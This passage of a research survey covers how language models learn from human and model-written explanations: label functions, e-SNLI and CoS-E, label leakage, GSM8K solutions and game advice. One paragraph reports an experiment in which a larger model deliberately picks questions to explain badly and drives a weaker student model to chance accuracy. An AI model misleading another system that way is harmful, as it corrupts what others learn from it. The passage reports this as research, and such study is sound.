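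Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation*, had a language model write labelling rules from only a short task description and the names of the labels. They added rules based on word statistics and on meaning, then used a small labelled set to filter out unreliable ones. Across eleven text-classification data sets, the rules labelled 98.9% of the examples on average, and the resulting classifiers scored 3% to 46% higher than those from earlier automatic methods. *SALUS* (2026) also combines unreliable rules, in this case to find wrong answers in benchmarks for translating questions into database queries.

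When a language model writes the rules, there is no human teacher whose accuracy could reach the student. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), by contrast, people wrote criteria for labelling tweets, and a language model applied them with no parser or classifier in between. The participants had no correct labels to check against while revising their criteria, so they could not easily tell whether a new version was better.

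## Explanations attached to individual examples

BabbleLabble turned a person's reason for one label into a rule for labeling other examples. Other researchers collected people's explanations of individual answers and trained language models on the text as written.

Two widely used collections are e-SNLI and CoS-E. e-SNLI adds explanations to about 570,000 pairs of sentences. The student decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, choosing between entailment, contradiction and neutral, the same three options that ExEnt scored. In one pair, the first sentence is about a baby who thinks a guitar looks fun to play with, and the second is "A blonde baby". The label is neutral, and the explanation is "Not all babies are blonde." CoS-E adds explanations to about 10,000 multiple-choice questions that require common sense. One asks when people buy more products, and the answer is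 during an economic boom. Its explanation is "being able to use", which is one of the wrong options. A bigger problem in a later version of CoS-E is that about 20% of the explanations come from a small set of duplicates unrelated to the questions, as Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*.

The people who wrote these explanations were justifying an answer they already had, so they have no test score to compare with a student's. The closest substitute is a check in which three of the researchers labelled a sample themselves and matched the official answer on 70% of the sentence pairs and 72% of the common-sense questions, give or take seven points. RoBERTa reaches 91% on the sentence pairs after training on all the labels. Its higher score doesn't show that it reasons better than the researchers, because it had half a million examples from which to learn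 how the original annotators distinguished "neutral" from "contradiction". All comparisons between teacher and student on these data sets are indirect, and most studies only measure the improvement over a no-explanation baseline.

### Input, target or demonstration

The most direct way to use an explanation is to give it to the model as input along with the example. New examples come without explanations, so the model needs a substitute, such as the explanation of a similar training example or one that another model writes.

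An explanation can also be an extra training target. The model learns to produce both the label and the explanation, and training reduces a weighted sum of its errors on the two:

total error = α × label error + (1 − α) × explanation error

Researchers hope that training a model to give reasons also improves its answers. Explanations can also be used without training, by including a few solved examples with their explanations in the prompt.

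For a long time, none of these uses reliably made models more accurate. Hase and colleagues tested two systems that used explanations as input and two that used them as targets with α at 0.5. The largest changes in accuracy were drops of 0.5 points on e-SNLI and 2.1 on the common-sense questions, neither of them significant. Hase and Bansal list several other studies that used written explanations as targets without any gain, and find it surprising that a model can learn to write coherent explanations without getting better at the task. This is probably because the combined error doesn't require the model to base its label on its explanation. For demonstrations, *FLamE* (Zhou, Zhang and Tan, 2023) cites an evaluation in which explanations helped only marginally, even with a 280-billion-parameter model. These findings don't extend to worked steps in arithmetic.

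Chan, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *KNIFE*, found a more successful method for small models. They first train one model to answer questions when given the explanation. A second model sees only the question and learns to reproduce the first model's internal numbers. This works only if the explanation affects the numbers that represent the question, so the researchers prevent the part of the first model that produces the answer from reading the explanation directly. Information from the explanation can then reach that part only through those numbers. The second model did better than ordinary training and several other uses of explanations on two data sets, whether people or models had written the explanations. It did less well on two others, and Chan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the explanations is critical.

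### When the explanation gives away the answer

A typical e-SNLI explanation says that the person is standing and therefore cannot be sitting. A reader can tell from this that the label is "contradiction" without seeing the pair of sentences. This is called label leakage. To measure it, Hase and colleagues had a model guess the answer from the explanation alone. It guessed correctly for about 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI and 85% of those in CoS-E. With three options, a model is right a third of the time by chance, so 85% would mean that about 78% of the CoS-E explanations revealed the answer.

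A model that receives human explanations at test time can therefore score very well without having learned the task. Given both the example and the human explanation, the model in this experiment gave the right answer for 98% of the sentence pairs and 90% of the common-sense questions. But the person who wrote the explanation had already done the reasoning, and would have to do it again for every new example.

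Leakage makes an explanation's benefit hard to measure, but it doesn't make the explanation bad, since a good reason usually implies its conclusion. Hase and colleagues separate the explanations that leak from those that don't, measure how much each group raises the model's accuracy, and average the two figures. By this measure, human explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 points on e-SNLI and 14.7 on CoS-E. The average weights both groups equally, even though only 3% of e-SNLI explanations don't leak, so 4.3 points is not the gain from a typical explanation.

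Training with explanations and then testing without them avoids leakage but can lower accuracy. Zhou and colleagues trained a RoBERTa classifier on 48 sentence pairs from e-SNLI. It scored 78.3% when trained and tested without explanations, but only 60.5% when its training input included human explanations and its test input did not, apparently because it had learned to rely on them.

### Explanations in training only

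*Evaluating Explanations* describes a test that avoids both problems. The student can use explanations to adjust how it learns, but its input is always the example alone. The paper compares this to applicants who study a university's past admission decisions. If the committee gave reasons for those decisions, the applicants should be better at predicting its decisions on new applications, for which it has given no reasons.

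In the test, the student trains twice on the same examples and teacher's answers, once with explanations and once without. The value of the explanations is the difference in simulation accuracy, which is how often the student gives the teacher's answer on new examples.

In this test, people explained examples by marking words in the text rather than writing sentences. In film reviews, they highlighted phrases that would make someone more or less likely to see the film, such as "this is one to see". For questions about a passage, they linked phrases that refer to the same thing, such as "mabel" in the question and "Mabel Pines" in the passage.

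The student was BERT, which gives each word in a text a weight called attention. In one version, training penalised attention on words that weren't highlighted. In another, the student also learned to predict which words were highlighted.

| Film reviews in training | No highlights | Highlights as extra target | Highlights guide attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 75.5% | 75.2% | 81.5% |
| 900 | 79.0% | 80.0% | 83.1% |
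| 1,200 | 81.1% | 82.5% | 84.0% |

Guiding the student's attention with 600 highlighted reviews worked about as well as using 1,200 reviews without highlights, so highlighting a review helped about as much as labeling another one. On the questions, the best method raised the F1 score from 28.9 to 37.3 with 500 training examples and from 49.0 to 54.0 with 2,500. Students did worse as the researchers randomly deleted more of the highlights (a correlation of −0.72), so the highlights themselves mattered.

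These results with highlights are real gains from human explanations, unlike most results with sentences. Highlights may be easier for the student to use because they mark words in the input and need no interpretation. But they also carry less information, because they can't add facts that aren't in the text.

### Agreeing with the teacher and being right

In the tests with human teachers, the teachers' answers were also the official labels, so the student's agreement with them was the same as its accuracy. In the rest of the paper, the teacher was a model that classified film reviews with 93.5% accuracy. Seven automatic methods each picked out the 10% of words that supposedly mattered most to the model's answer. With 2,000 training reviews, the best method raised the student's agreement with the model from 92.6% to 95.2%.

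Simulation accuracy is no substitute for the teacher-student gap. A student that disagrees with the model on 4.8% of the reviews could be anywhere from 88.7% accurate, if the model was right about all of those reviews, to 98.3% accurate, if the model was wrong about all of them. A student that always agreed with the model would repeat all its mistakes and score 93.5%. Equal accuracy does not imply agreement either. Two people who each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly may give the same answer to only 60% of them.

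The test deals well with leakage. The researchers made up a worthless explanation that highlights the opening words of a review if the answer is "positive" and the next few words if it is "negative". This code would reveal every answer if it were available at test time, but providing it only in training lowered agreement from 91.5% to 82.8% with 1,000 reviews. Highlighting randomly chosen words didn't help either (90.6%).

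The researchers also tried the test on 30 crowd workers. Each saw 60 reviews, 40 of them with highlights explaining the model's answer, and had to predict its answers on the other 20. The researchers chose reviews so that the model was wrong about half of them, because otherwise people could have predicted its answers well just by judging the reviews themselves. The groups with highlights from two real methods scored 68% and 69%, while the group with random highlights scored 75%. With about ten people per group, these differences were not significant, and the experiment provides no evidence that the highlights helped people predict the model's answers.

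### When the explanation of one example helps with another

An explanation of one example can help with later ones only if the student can find it and apply it. Hase and Bansal used their counting task to study what this requires. In the published example, a sequence begins with the code 962, followed by a 1. The explanation for code 962 consists of the numbers 80, 40, 17 and 27. If the number after the code is 1, the label depends on whether the sequence contains more 80s than 40s. If it is 2, the comparison is between 17s and 27s. The code is like the topic of a question, and the explanation like a fact about that topic. The student consists of a search model that looks for explanations of training examples and a classifier that reads them together with the new sequence.

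First, the explanation must contain something the student can't easily work out from the labels. With two codes and 2,500 examples of each, the classifier did as well without explanations as with them. With 500 codes and ten examples of each, it got only 62.2% right without them.

The new example must also contain something that links it to the right explanation. When the researchers removed the code from the sequences, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%, barely better than chance. There also has to be a relevant explanation to find. In one version, each code occurred only once in training and the test used new codes, so no explanation fitted exactly. Explanations then added 7.6 points to accuracy if similar codes had similar explanations, and 4.3 points if they didn't.

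Even the right explanation doesn't help if the classifier can't interpret it. Hase and Bansal tried a shorter explanation that contained only the two numbers to count, which a person would probably find clearer. The classifier got only about 75% right, the same score it would get by answering "yes" whenever either pair of numbers passed the test. The explanation was just two more numbers at the end of a row of numbers, and nothing in training indicated that these were the ones to count. The researchers warn against assuming that a model interprets an explanation as a person would.

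The last two conditions concern training. The classifier had to be reasonably good before the search model could learn from it, and the search model had to start out good enough to give the classifier something useful. Training both from the beginning failed.

### No gain on real data

Hase and Bansal then applied the same method to e-SNLI and two data sets about relations between names or nouns, TACRED and SemEval. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of them, whatever the number of training examples. On the full e-SNLI data, accuracy was 91.1% without explanations and 91.4% with them, and the margin of error rules out a gain of much more than one point. The largest gain was 0.6 points, on TACRED with 10,000 examples. Increasing the number of TACRED labels from 5,000 to 10,000 raised accuracy by twice as much.

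The TACRED explanations came from Wang and colleagues, whose NExT system had turned them into rules with good results. The two findings are compatible because NExT used the rules to label sentences for a student that had few labels of its own, while Hase and Bansal's student already had at least 5,000 labels and only 169 explanations to add.

Each of the 549,367 training examples in e-SNLI has an explanation, so a shortage of explanations can't be the reason there. Hase and Bansal suggest that at least one of their conditions was not met but can't tell which. The first is a plausible candidate. A language model has already learned from text that not all babies are blonde, so the sentence may add nothing new. Hase and Bansal expect that as models improve, they will need fewer explanations because they will have learned more already, but will also get better at using the ones that contain something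 new.

The obvious remedy is to explain things that models don't know, but most of the data sets with human explanations are about common sense and everyday scenes, where crowd workers have no special knowledge to pass on.

### Bad explanations that help anyway

Zhou and colleagues got a clear gain on e-SNLI, but apparently not because the explanations were sound. Their system uses GPT-3 to write an explanation for each possible label. For the sentence "Men playing frisbee in the woods" and the claim that a group is playing, the explanations might be that the men are playing a game of frisbee (for the label "true"), that frisbee is not a type of game ("false"), and that the men might be playing a game ("maybe"). A smaller RoBERTa model takes the pair and one explanation at a time as input and scores all three labels. The system then picks the label with the highest of the nine scores.

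With 16 training examples per label, the system scored 84.3%, compared with 78.6% for GPT-3, the best baseline without explanations. Yet when the researchers checked GPT-3's explanations for 20 sentence pairs, only 45% of those written for the correct label supported it. 95% contained wording typical of that label, such as "implies" for entailment or "not know" for neutral.

Zhou and colleagues changed the explanations at test time to see whether their wording alone was enough to help. Replacing nouns and verbs, which turned "The man is smiling, not frowning" into "The sailor is creating, not working", changed only 4.5% of the system's answers. Swapping in an explanation from another example with the same label changed 7.5%. They conclude that the explanations help mainly because of cues in the wording.

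GPT-3 writes an explanation for every label, so the wording can't be informative just because it names a label. But GPT-3 used the fitting wording less often when the label was wrong (75% of the time) than when it was right. Awkward wording may therefore be a sign that GPT-3 had difficulty justifying the label. If so, the student is learning GPT-3's prediction of the answer, and the reasons matter little. In the ExpBERT experiment, explanations made of random words also raised the score, so a higher score doesn't prove that the student understood the text.

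The control has a weakness, though. The system combines its answers with those of a version that is given no explanations, so many answers would stay the same whatever the researchers did to the explanations. Using explanations from examples with a *different* label would have been a stronger test.

The gain also depends on the data. On e-HANS, a set of sentence pairs built from templates, the system beat the best original baseline by only 1.2 points. GPT-3 later scored 85.7% on e-HANS with a few solved examples in its prompt and no explanations, compared with the system's 71.9%. On e-SNLI, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with the same kind of prompt, which was lower than the system's score.

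### Explanations by people and by models

If an explanation only has to help a classifier, a language model could write it more cheaply than a person. *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues, 2025) compared human-written explanations with those from four language models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3. It used 840 sentence pairs from e-SNLI and the 750 health claims in HealthFC. Medical experts had labelled each health claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and HealthFC includes a brief explanation of each verdict.

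The researchers then trained four small classifiers from the BERT family with the explanations, and gave the explanations to three language models in a prompt, without training. All seven models had the explanations at test time. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no explanation. The figures for human explanations are derived from the published differences.

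| Student and data | Human explanations | Model-written explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifiers, e-SNLI | +29 | +8 to +19 |
| Trained classifiers, HealthFC | +3 | +4 to +7 |
| Prompted language models, e-SNLI | +15 | −16 to −7 |
| Prompted language models, HealthFC | −9 | −8 to +5 |

The comparison between human and model-written explanations on e-SNLI isn't fair, because nearly all the human explanations leak the label. Dhaini and colleagues told the language models not to reveal or hint at the label, but the people who wrote the e-SNLI explanations had no such restriction in mind. The human explanations did far better, and their gain of 29 points is about what one would expect if the classifier could get the label from the explanation. Randomly chosen explanations worked less well than the real ones, but that doesn't show how much of the gain came from useful reasons and how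 much from leaked labels.

On HealthFC, whose explanations summarise medical evidence, the trained classifiers did slightly better with the model-written explanations. Human explanations lowered the accuracy of two of the three prompted models by around ten points on the same dataset. Dhaini and colleagues suggest, without testing either idea, that these models had never learned to use the explanations, and that on e-SNLI the model-written ones may have clashed with the models' own reasoning.

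The leakage-adjusted scores from Hase and colleagues are a fairer comparison, though with older models. Explanations from their best system scored 6.7 points on e-SNLI, compared with 4.3 for human explanations. On CoS-E, the system's explanations scored 10.3 and the human ones 14.7. The margins of error overlap on both datasets. The system had learned to write explanations from human examples, so its results still depended on human work.

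### Whether the benefit lasts

*Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023) tested whether explanations help a student model on the questions being explained and on later ones. It used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. On the explained questions, a small language model got 58% right when it reasoned from its own explanations and up to 63% with those of a larger model. Human explanations helped more than model-written ones. The researchers had checked up to 100 of the human explanations to make sure that they did not state the answer outright.

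In the test on later questions, a model with 65 billion parameters wrote explanations for a student model with 7 billion. In each of five rounds, the larger model chose two questions, explained them and added them to the student's prompt. The student then answered new questions without further help, and its accuracy rose from 55% to 61.6%.

Part of this rise came from having more solved examples, since the student reached 59% with the same number of examples and no explanations. Compared with that result, the explanations added between two and three points, and up to four after some rounds (p = 0.04). When the student's prompt contained its own explanations instead, its accuracy fell as the rounds went on. Those explanations had the same format, so the gain probably depended on the quality of the explanations as well as on seeing answers laid out with reasons.

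Saha and colleagues did not test whether human-written explanations help the student on later questions. Human explanations helped more on the explained questions, so they might also help more on later ones, but the facts that explain one question may not be useful for the next. The student also tended to follow bad explanations. When the larger model chose to explain the questions on which it expected its help to do the most harm, explaining 60% of them was enough to reduce the small student's accuracy to chance.

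## Human-written solutions to mathematics problems

A worked solution to a mathematics problem also explains a single example, but the student learns to write such solutions itself, so it can work through new problems that come without one. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known collection, GSM8K. It contains about 8,500 school word problems, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing, and each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.

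### Correct solutions from untested teachers

Contractors wrote both the problems and the solutions, and were told to explain as much as possible in their own style. Other workers then solved every problem again, and the researchers fixed or discarded any problem where the answers differed. When the researchers repeated the check on a smaller set, workers still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems.

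Later checks found similar or higher error rates, depending on what counts as an error. *KisMATH* (2025) reports 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions among 1,000 test problems. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) judged 26 of 300 questions to be badly written but found only one wrong answer. So about 99% of the official answers seem to be right.

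The error rate in the finished collection doesn't measure the teachers' accuracy, because the contractors made up their own problems and the checks removed most of their mistakes before anyone counted the rest. Even a contractor who got a third of the problems wrong would have added hardly any errors to the finished collection. OpenAI's *grade school math*, a post about the same work, gives the closest thing to a human test score: a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. The children hadn't written any of the solutions, so all comparisons between teacher and student here are indirect.

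### Learning one word at a time

Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned models from the GPT-3 family, meaning that they continued training existing models on the new texts. The model sees a problem and the beginning of its solution, and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token). Training reduces this error:

error = −Σ log p(next word of the solution | problem and earlier words)

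A word adds 0.7 to the error if the model gave it a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if the model gave it 1%. This calculation is the same whether or not the word matters to the argument, so an unusual phrase can add more to the error than a wrong number.

In one GSM8K problem, Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars, and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. In the human-written solution, Brad gets 100/5 = 20 dollars, so Jeff gets 20 × 4 = 80. The writer doesn't explain that the 5 is Brad's one share plus Jeff's four. Most readers will fill in this step without noticing, but a model that trains on solutions like this has to predict a 5 that appears nowhere in the problem. It might learn to add up the shares, or it might learn to add one to the multiple given in the problem, which fails when three people divide the money.

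This was a test problem, and the largest fine-tuned model got it wrong for a different reason. It correctly wrote 5x = 100, but then gave x as 25 instead of 20 and concluded that Jeff gets 25 × 4 = 100 dollars. The models had a calculator, but it didn't prevent this error because the model entered only the number 25, not the division 100/5.

Cobbe and colleagues note that their models had no mechanism for correcting such errors. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will solve 81% of two-step problems but only 43% of eight-step ones.

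### The first students, and students now

After fine-tuning on the human solutions, a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems, compared with 5.2% when it was fine-tuned to give only the final answer. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from what the model learned from the human steps and how much came from being able to write out calculations before answering.

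Accuracy rose slowly with model size. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters to reach 80%, which implies a score of about 35% for their largest model (175 billion parameters). To reach 80% at that size, the model would have needed at least a hundred times as many training problems.

OpenAI improved its results by adding a verifier, a second model that estimates whether a solution is correct. The fine-tuned model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and the verifier learned to tell those with the right final answer from the rest. On a test problem, the system again wrote 100 solutions and gave the answer from the one the verifier rated highest. With a verifier, the 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. OpenAI reported that its system scored 55% on the problems the children took. Random guessing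 would score close to zero, so 55% would be a little over half the accuracy of a teacher who scored 99%.

The verifier's training used the human solutions mainly for their correct answers, so a solution with faulty reasoning and the right answer counted as correct. Taking more samples stopped helping after about 400 per problem, probably because the system began to find wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

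These scores are now out of date. By January 2025 the leading models solved about 95% of GSM8K, and some developers had stopped reporting results on it. Vendrow and colleagues found that the share of flawed questions in their sample was higher than the error rates of such models, although the models still made some real mistakes on simple word problems.

That success can't be credited to the contractors, because today's models have also trained on vast amounts of other text, much of it mathematical, and many have practised on problems with checkable answers. A right answer also doesn't prove that a model learned its teacher's reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that models trained only on valid solutions to school problems sometimes reach the right answer through invalid steps, and do so more often on problems harder than those in training. In more than half of the invalid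 solutions, the arithmetic was correct but some steps didn't fit the problem.

### The same problems with model-written solutions

In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) tested whether human solutions can be improved on as training data, even if almost all of them are correct. They fine-tuned two small models on 1,000 problems at a time, with solutions by people, GPT-4 or Claude 3.5. The problems came from GSM8K and the algebra part of MATH, a collection of competition problems.

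| Solutions used in training | Mistral 7B, GSM8K | Llama 2 13B, GSM8K | Mistral 7B, algebra | Llama 2 13B, algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 35.0% | 18.5% | 12.5% |
| Human | 43.4% | 36.4% | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| GPT-4 | 59.7% | 42.8% | 30.2% | 15.0% |
| Claude 3.5 | 58.6% | 43.3% | 27.7% | 13.7% |

The human solutions raised accuracy by two points at most, and they could also lower it. Mistral's score on GSM8K fell from 41.3% to 26.4% after training on the human algebra solutions, whereas training on GPT-4's algebra solutions raised it to 55.3%. Every problem had one solution, so the advantage of the model-written solutions can't come from having more of them. Model-written advice about video games has a similar advantage over advice from people.

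Correctness does not explain why models learn less from human-written solutions than from model-written ones. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on sets of 594 GSM8K solutions. With human solutions, Gemma 2 2B reached 29% accuracy and Llama 3.1 8B reached 39%. With solutions by a larger Gemma model that all had the wrong final answer, they reached 40% and 59%, at least as good as with that model's correct solutions.

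Some of the "wrong" answers may have been right, but probably only a minority. If 1.1% of the training problems have a wrong official answer, as in the test set, a correct solution would count as wrong on about 80 problems, which leaves more than 500 others. The more likely reason is that most of the steps were sound. When Chandra and colleagues read ten such solutions to MATH problems, six had only minor faults. They also had the larger model write thoroughly flawed solutions, with made-up formulas. Training on those alone cut Gemma 2B's score on MATH to 8%, compared with 17% for human solutions and 23% for the larger model's correct ones.

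### More detail or more familiar wording

GPT-4's algebra solutions were twice as long as the human ones, so the student may simply have benefited from more detail. Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 add steps to the human GSM8K solutions while keeping their style. Mistral's score rose from 43.4% to 50.6%, so the extra detail probably helped. But Mistral scored 59.7% with GPT-4's own solutions, which were little more than half as long as the expanded human ones. Asking GPT-4 for longer step-by-step solutions lowered the score to 57.4%, so more detail stops helping past a certain point.

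Ren and colleagues favor familiarity as the explanation. They measured it by perplexity (*e* raised to the average error per word), which is lower for more familiar text. Before any fine-tuning, human solutions had higher perplexity than model-written ones on all the tasks.

The researchers had GPT-4 and Claude each paraphrase its own solutions to vary the wording but not the content, then compared the versions that were more familiar to Mistral with those that were less familiar.

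| Solutions | Test | Familiar wording | Unfamiliar wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 60.0% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4 | Algebra | 30.3% | 23.1% |
| Claude 3.5 | GSM8K | 58.6% | 49.4% |
| Claude 3.5 | Algebra | 27.7% | 21.8% |

Wording alone therefore made a difference of five to nine points, if the paraphrases kept the meaning. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that wording mattered more than sound reasons in explanations of labels.

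A stronger model's solutions might contain better mathematics, so Ren and colleagues also ran a test without one. Mistral rewrote the human GSM8K solutions in its own style, and the researchers kept the 74% that still had the right answer. Training on these gave 51.0% accuracy, compared with 43.4% for the full set of originals and 44.9% for correct solutions that Mistral had found by itself. The human solutions therefore contained something useful, but the student could hardly learn it from the original text. Mistral may also have filled in missing steps as it rewrote, in which case the gain is not due to wording alone.

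Chandra and colleagues had a similar result on MATH. Paraphrasing the human solutions, with instructions not to add detail, raised the accuracy of Gemma 2B from 17% to 20% and of the 9-billion-parameter version from 30% to 37%, which was better than training on model-written solutions. Yet the paraphrases were hardly more familiar to the model than the originals, with a perplexity of 3.87 compared with 4.00. Perplexity may be a poor measure of what helped. A single model writes more consistently than many contractors with "their own diverse linguistic styles", and that consistency could matter as much as familiarity.

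### Deleting steps and filling them in

*Mind the Gap* (2025) tested the effect of omitted steps by deleting steps from training solutions. The student was Llama 3.1 8B, and the solutions came from MetaMathQA, a set of 395,000 problems derived from GSM8K and MATH. The table gives the student's best GSM8K score during a short training run.

| Steps deleted from each solution | Best score |
|---|---|
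| None | 70.5% |
| One | 66.6% |
| Two | 61.8% |
| Three | 48.4% |
| All but the final statement of the answer | 17.7% |

With three steps missing, the student did worse than the same model without fine-tuning, which scored 54.2% with four solved examples in its prompt. Deleting steps at random is probably more harmful than the omissions people make, because a writer usually skips a step that seems obvious, like adding up Jeff's and Brad's shares, whereas the experiment could remove any step except the last.

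Restoring missing steps is a more realistic test. Researchers trained a model to find and fill gaps in solutions, then applied it to NuminaMath, which contains 859,000 problems from examinations, competitions and online forums. Training on the filled-in solutions raised Llama's average over six tests from 43.9% to 49.7%, but its score on GSM8K, an easier test, rose by only one point, so the added steps helped mostly on harder problems. Their location also mattered. For a small model specialised in mathematics, filling the detected gaps added 3.4 points, while inserting steps at random places added 0.6.

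### Whether strong models still learn from people

Training on ordinary human solutions can make stronger student models less accurate. In *Mind the Gap*, fine-tuning on the 15,000 human solutions from GSM8K and MATH raised Llama's GSM8K score from 54.2% to 65.1% but lowered the specialised model's from 79.0% to 74.5%. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a model by the company Cohere, states that model-written mathematics data worked better than human-written data and that the company relied heavily on the model-written data.

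People might be better teachers if they wrote down all their thoughts, including the dead ends. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, asked experienced competition solvers to do this for 50 hard problems. The solutions averaged about 3,000 tokens, far longer than a textbook's. The volunteers revised them three times. They first added phrases such as "But wait...", then added simple special cases, and finally put the steps in the order in which someone might discover them.

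Qwen2.5-32B learned less from human-written solutions than from another model's solutions to the same 50 problems. After training on the human solutions, it solved between 3.9% and 5.5% of a set of competition problems, depending on the version. It solved 19.3% after training on solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, a model built for long reasoning. Having a language model edit the human solutions raised their result to 10.0% at best.

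Du and colleagues then varied the model-written solutions to find out what made them effective. Fifty solutions with wrong answers gave 21.2%, and removing phrases like "but wait" still gave 18.7%. Five solutions to each of ten problems worked about as well as one solution to each of fifty. Solutions with average lengths from 2,400 to 7,900 tokens gave between 19.7% and 23.3%. The remaining explanation is the structure or style of the text, and the researchers suspect that the human solutions, by many different writers, were too inconsistent. QwQ's solutions may also have worked better because they were more familiar to the student, which comes from the same developer. Fifty solutions are too few to teach much mathematics and mostly change how the student approaches a problem, so the experiment is a poor guide to how much human knowledge the student could absorb.

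Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, found a way to use expert solutions with stronger models. Direct training on them again lowered performance. Instead, the student first writes a full solution of its own with the expert's in view. Where an expert's geometry proof takes for granted that an angle is acute, the student's version proves it. The risk is that the student, knowing where it has to end up, forces its way there with a bad argument. To discourage this, training compares the student with two copies of the original model:

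error = D(student, copy with the full solution) − γ × D(student, copy with only the intermediate results)

D measures how much two models' probabilities for the next word differ. The student learns to resemble the copy that has read the expert's reasoning and to differ from the copy that can only go straight from one result to the next. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the student is trained to differ from the second copy.

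The method improved Qwen2.5-7B with 417 solutions to problems that the model had failed to solve in 32 attempts. It also improved two versions of Qwen3, a reasoning model, with 669 olympiad problems and solutions from a coach of the US team. The experts' steps seem to have been necessary, because Qwen2.5 got worse when it was given only the answers and had to justify them itself. The main measure, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts, rose by up to 31%. That is useful if something can pick out the right attempt, but it doesn't show how often a single attempt is right. On science questions, Mendes and colleagues found that Qwen3's accuracy with a single attempt changed by less than one point.

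The rewriter can be a weak model. In *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model rewrote people's solutions from an online forum. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the rewritten solutions scored higher than the rewriter and higher than it had before this training, so at least part of what it learned probably came from the people on the forum.

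## Advice from players of new video games

The students in the mathematics experiments could learn only from the solutions, but someone who reads advice about an unfamiliar video game can also play the game and may find out within a minute whether the advice is right. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, studied how people and a model combine advice with experience.

Their ten games have hidden rules. Players see a grid of coloured squares, control one of them, and must find out what the others do and how to win. In beesAndBirds, for instance, players win by reaching the green squares, and touching a yellow one kills them. Each game has four levels with the same rules. Players had 15 lives per game and lost one each time they lost a level.

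The 120 participants played five games each. A third relied only on their own experience. Another third also read a message from one earlier player in the first group, and the rest read a message from a model that had learned the game by playing. Writers earned up to 20 cents per game for their own play, plus a bonus equal to their reader's, so they had a reason to write helpful messages.

The people in the first group are both the human teachers and the no-explanation baseline. Their scores show how they learned each game from scratch, and nobody tested them again after they wrote their messages, so a student who needs fewer lives than the teacher did doesn't necessarily know more. The student's score also reflects both advice and experience, since a student can get a useless message and still work out the game. The experiment therefore compares students with teachers only indirectly, and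 mainly measures how much advice speeds up learning.

### How the model weighs a message

The model student represents each possible set of rules as a small program that says how each colour behaves, what happens when two colours touch, and how the player wins or loses. Even with five kinds of object there are more than 10^20 possible rule sets, so the model keeps only 20 candidates at a time. It weighs each candidate T as follows:

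P(T | experience, message) ∝ P(experience | T) × P(message | T) × P(T)

The last term favours simple rule sets. For the experience term, the model runs the candidate rules as a game, repeats its latest action in 20 simulations, and counts how often the result matches what actually happened. For the message term, it prompts the language model Llama 3.1 70B with the candidate rules and a request for advice to a new player, then calculates the probability that Llama would write exactly the message received.

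Suppose the message is "yellow kills you", and two rule sets differ only in whether yellow is deadly or harmless. Most pairs of colours have no effect on each other, so say the deadly version starts with a probability of 10% and the harmless one with 90%. A speaker who believes yellow is deadly might write these exact words one time in 1,000, and one who believes it is harmless one time in 100,000. Both figures are tiny because there are many ways to phrase advice, but only their ratio of 100 to 1 affects the result. The message changes the odds that yellow is deadly from 1:9 to 100:9, or from a probability of 10% to about 92%.

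If the player then touches yellow and survives, which is 100 times as likely if yellow is harmless, the odds that it is deadly fall back to 1:9, where they were before the message. But a player who is 92% sure that yellow is deadly will avoid touching it, so a false warning can go untested for a long time.

The model improves its candidates by copying the more probable ones and changing one rule at a time. The language model answers multiple-choice questions about the message, such as what happens when the player touches yellow, and the answers guide which changes the model tries. In the game, the model favors contacts for which its candidates predict different outcomes. If 12 of the 20 candidates predict that yellow kills the player and 8 predict that it does nothing, the exploration value of touching yellow is 1 − 12/20 = 0.4. If all 20 predict the same outcome, the value is zero.

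To keep the calculation manageable, Colas and colleagues have the model assume that the adviser knows the true rules. But the human students read a warning that the message they received might contain mistakes.

### How much faster students learned

The learning score is the normalised area under the learning curve and ranges from 0 to 1. The curve shows the share of the four levels a player has completed after each life, so the score is in effect the curve's average height. Over ten lives, a player who completes all four levels in the first life scores 1, and a player who never completes any scores 0. A player who completes no levels in the first five lives and all four in the sixth scores 0.5. An increase of 0.1 is equivalent to completing all four levels one life sooner.

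| Student | Gain from human advice | Gain from model advice |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Models | 0.04 | 0.088 |

All four gains are statistically significant. With human advice, the median number of attempts needed fell from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for models. The models' score probably rose less because they were already faster without advice and had less room to improve.

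Advice helped partly by preventing accidents. In four of the games, players who had read a warning about a particular danger died 37% to 67% less often than those who hadn't. Advice also pointed players to things they might have taken a long time to find. In relational, a game about combining objects, players who had read that they could make tools found the essential combinations 43% to 83% faster.

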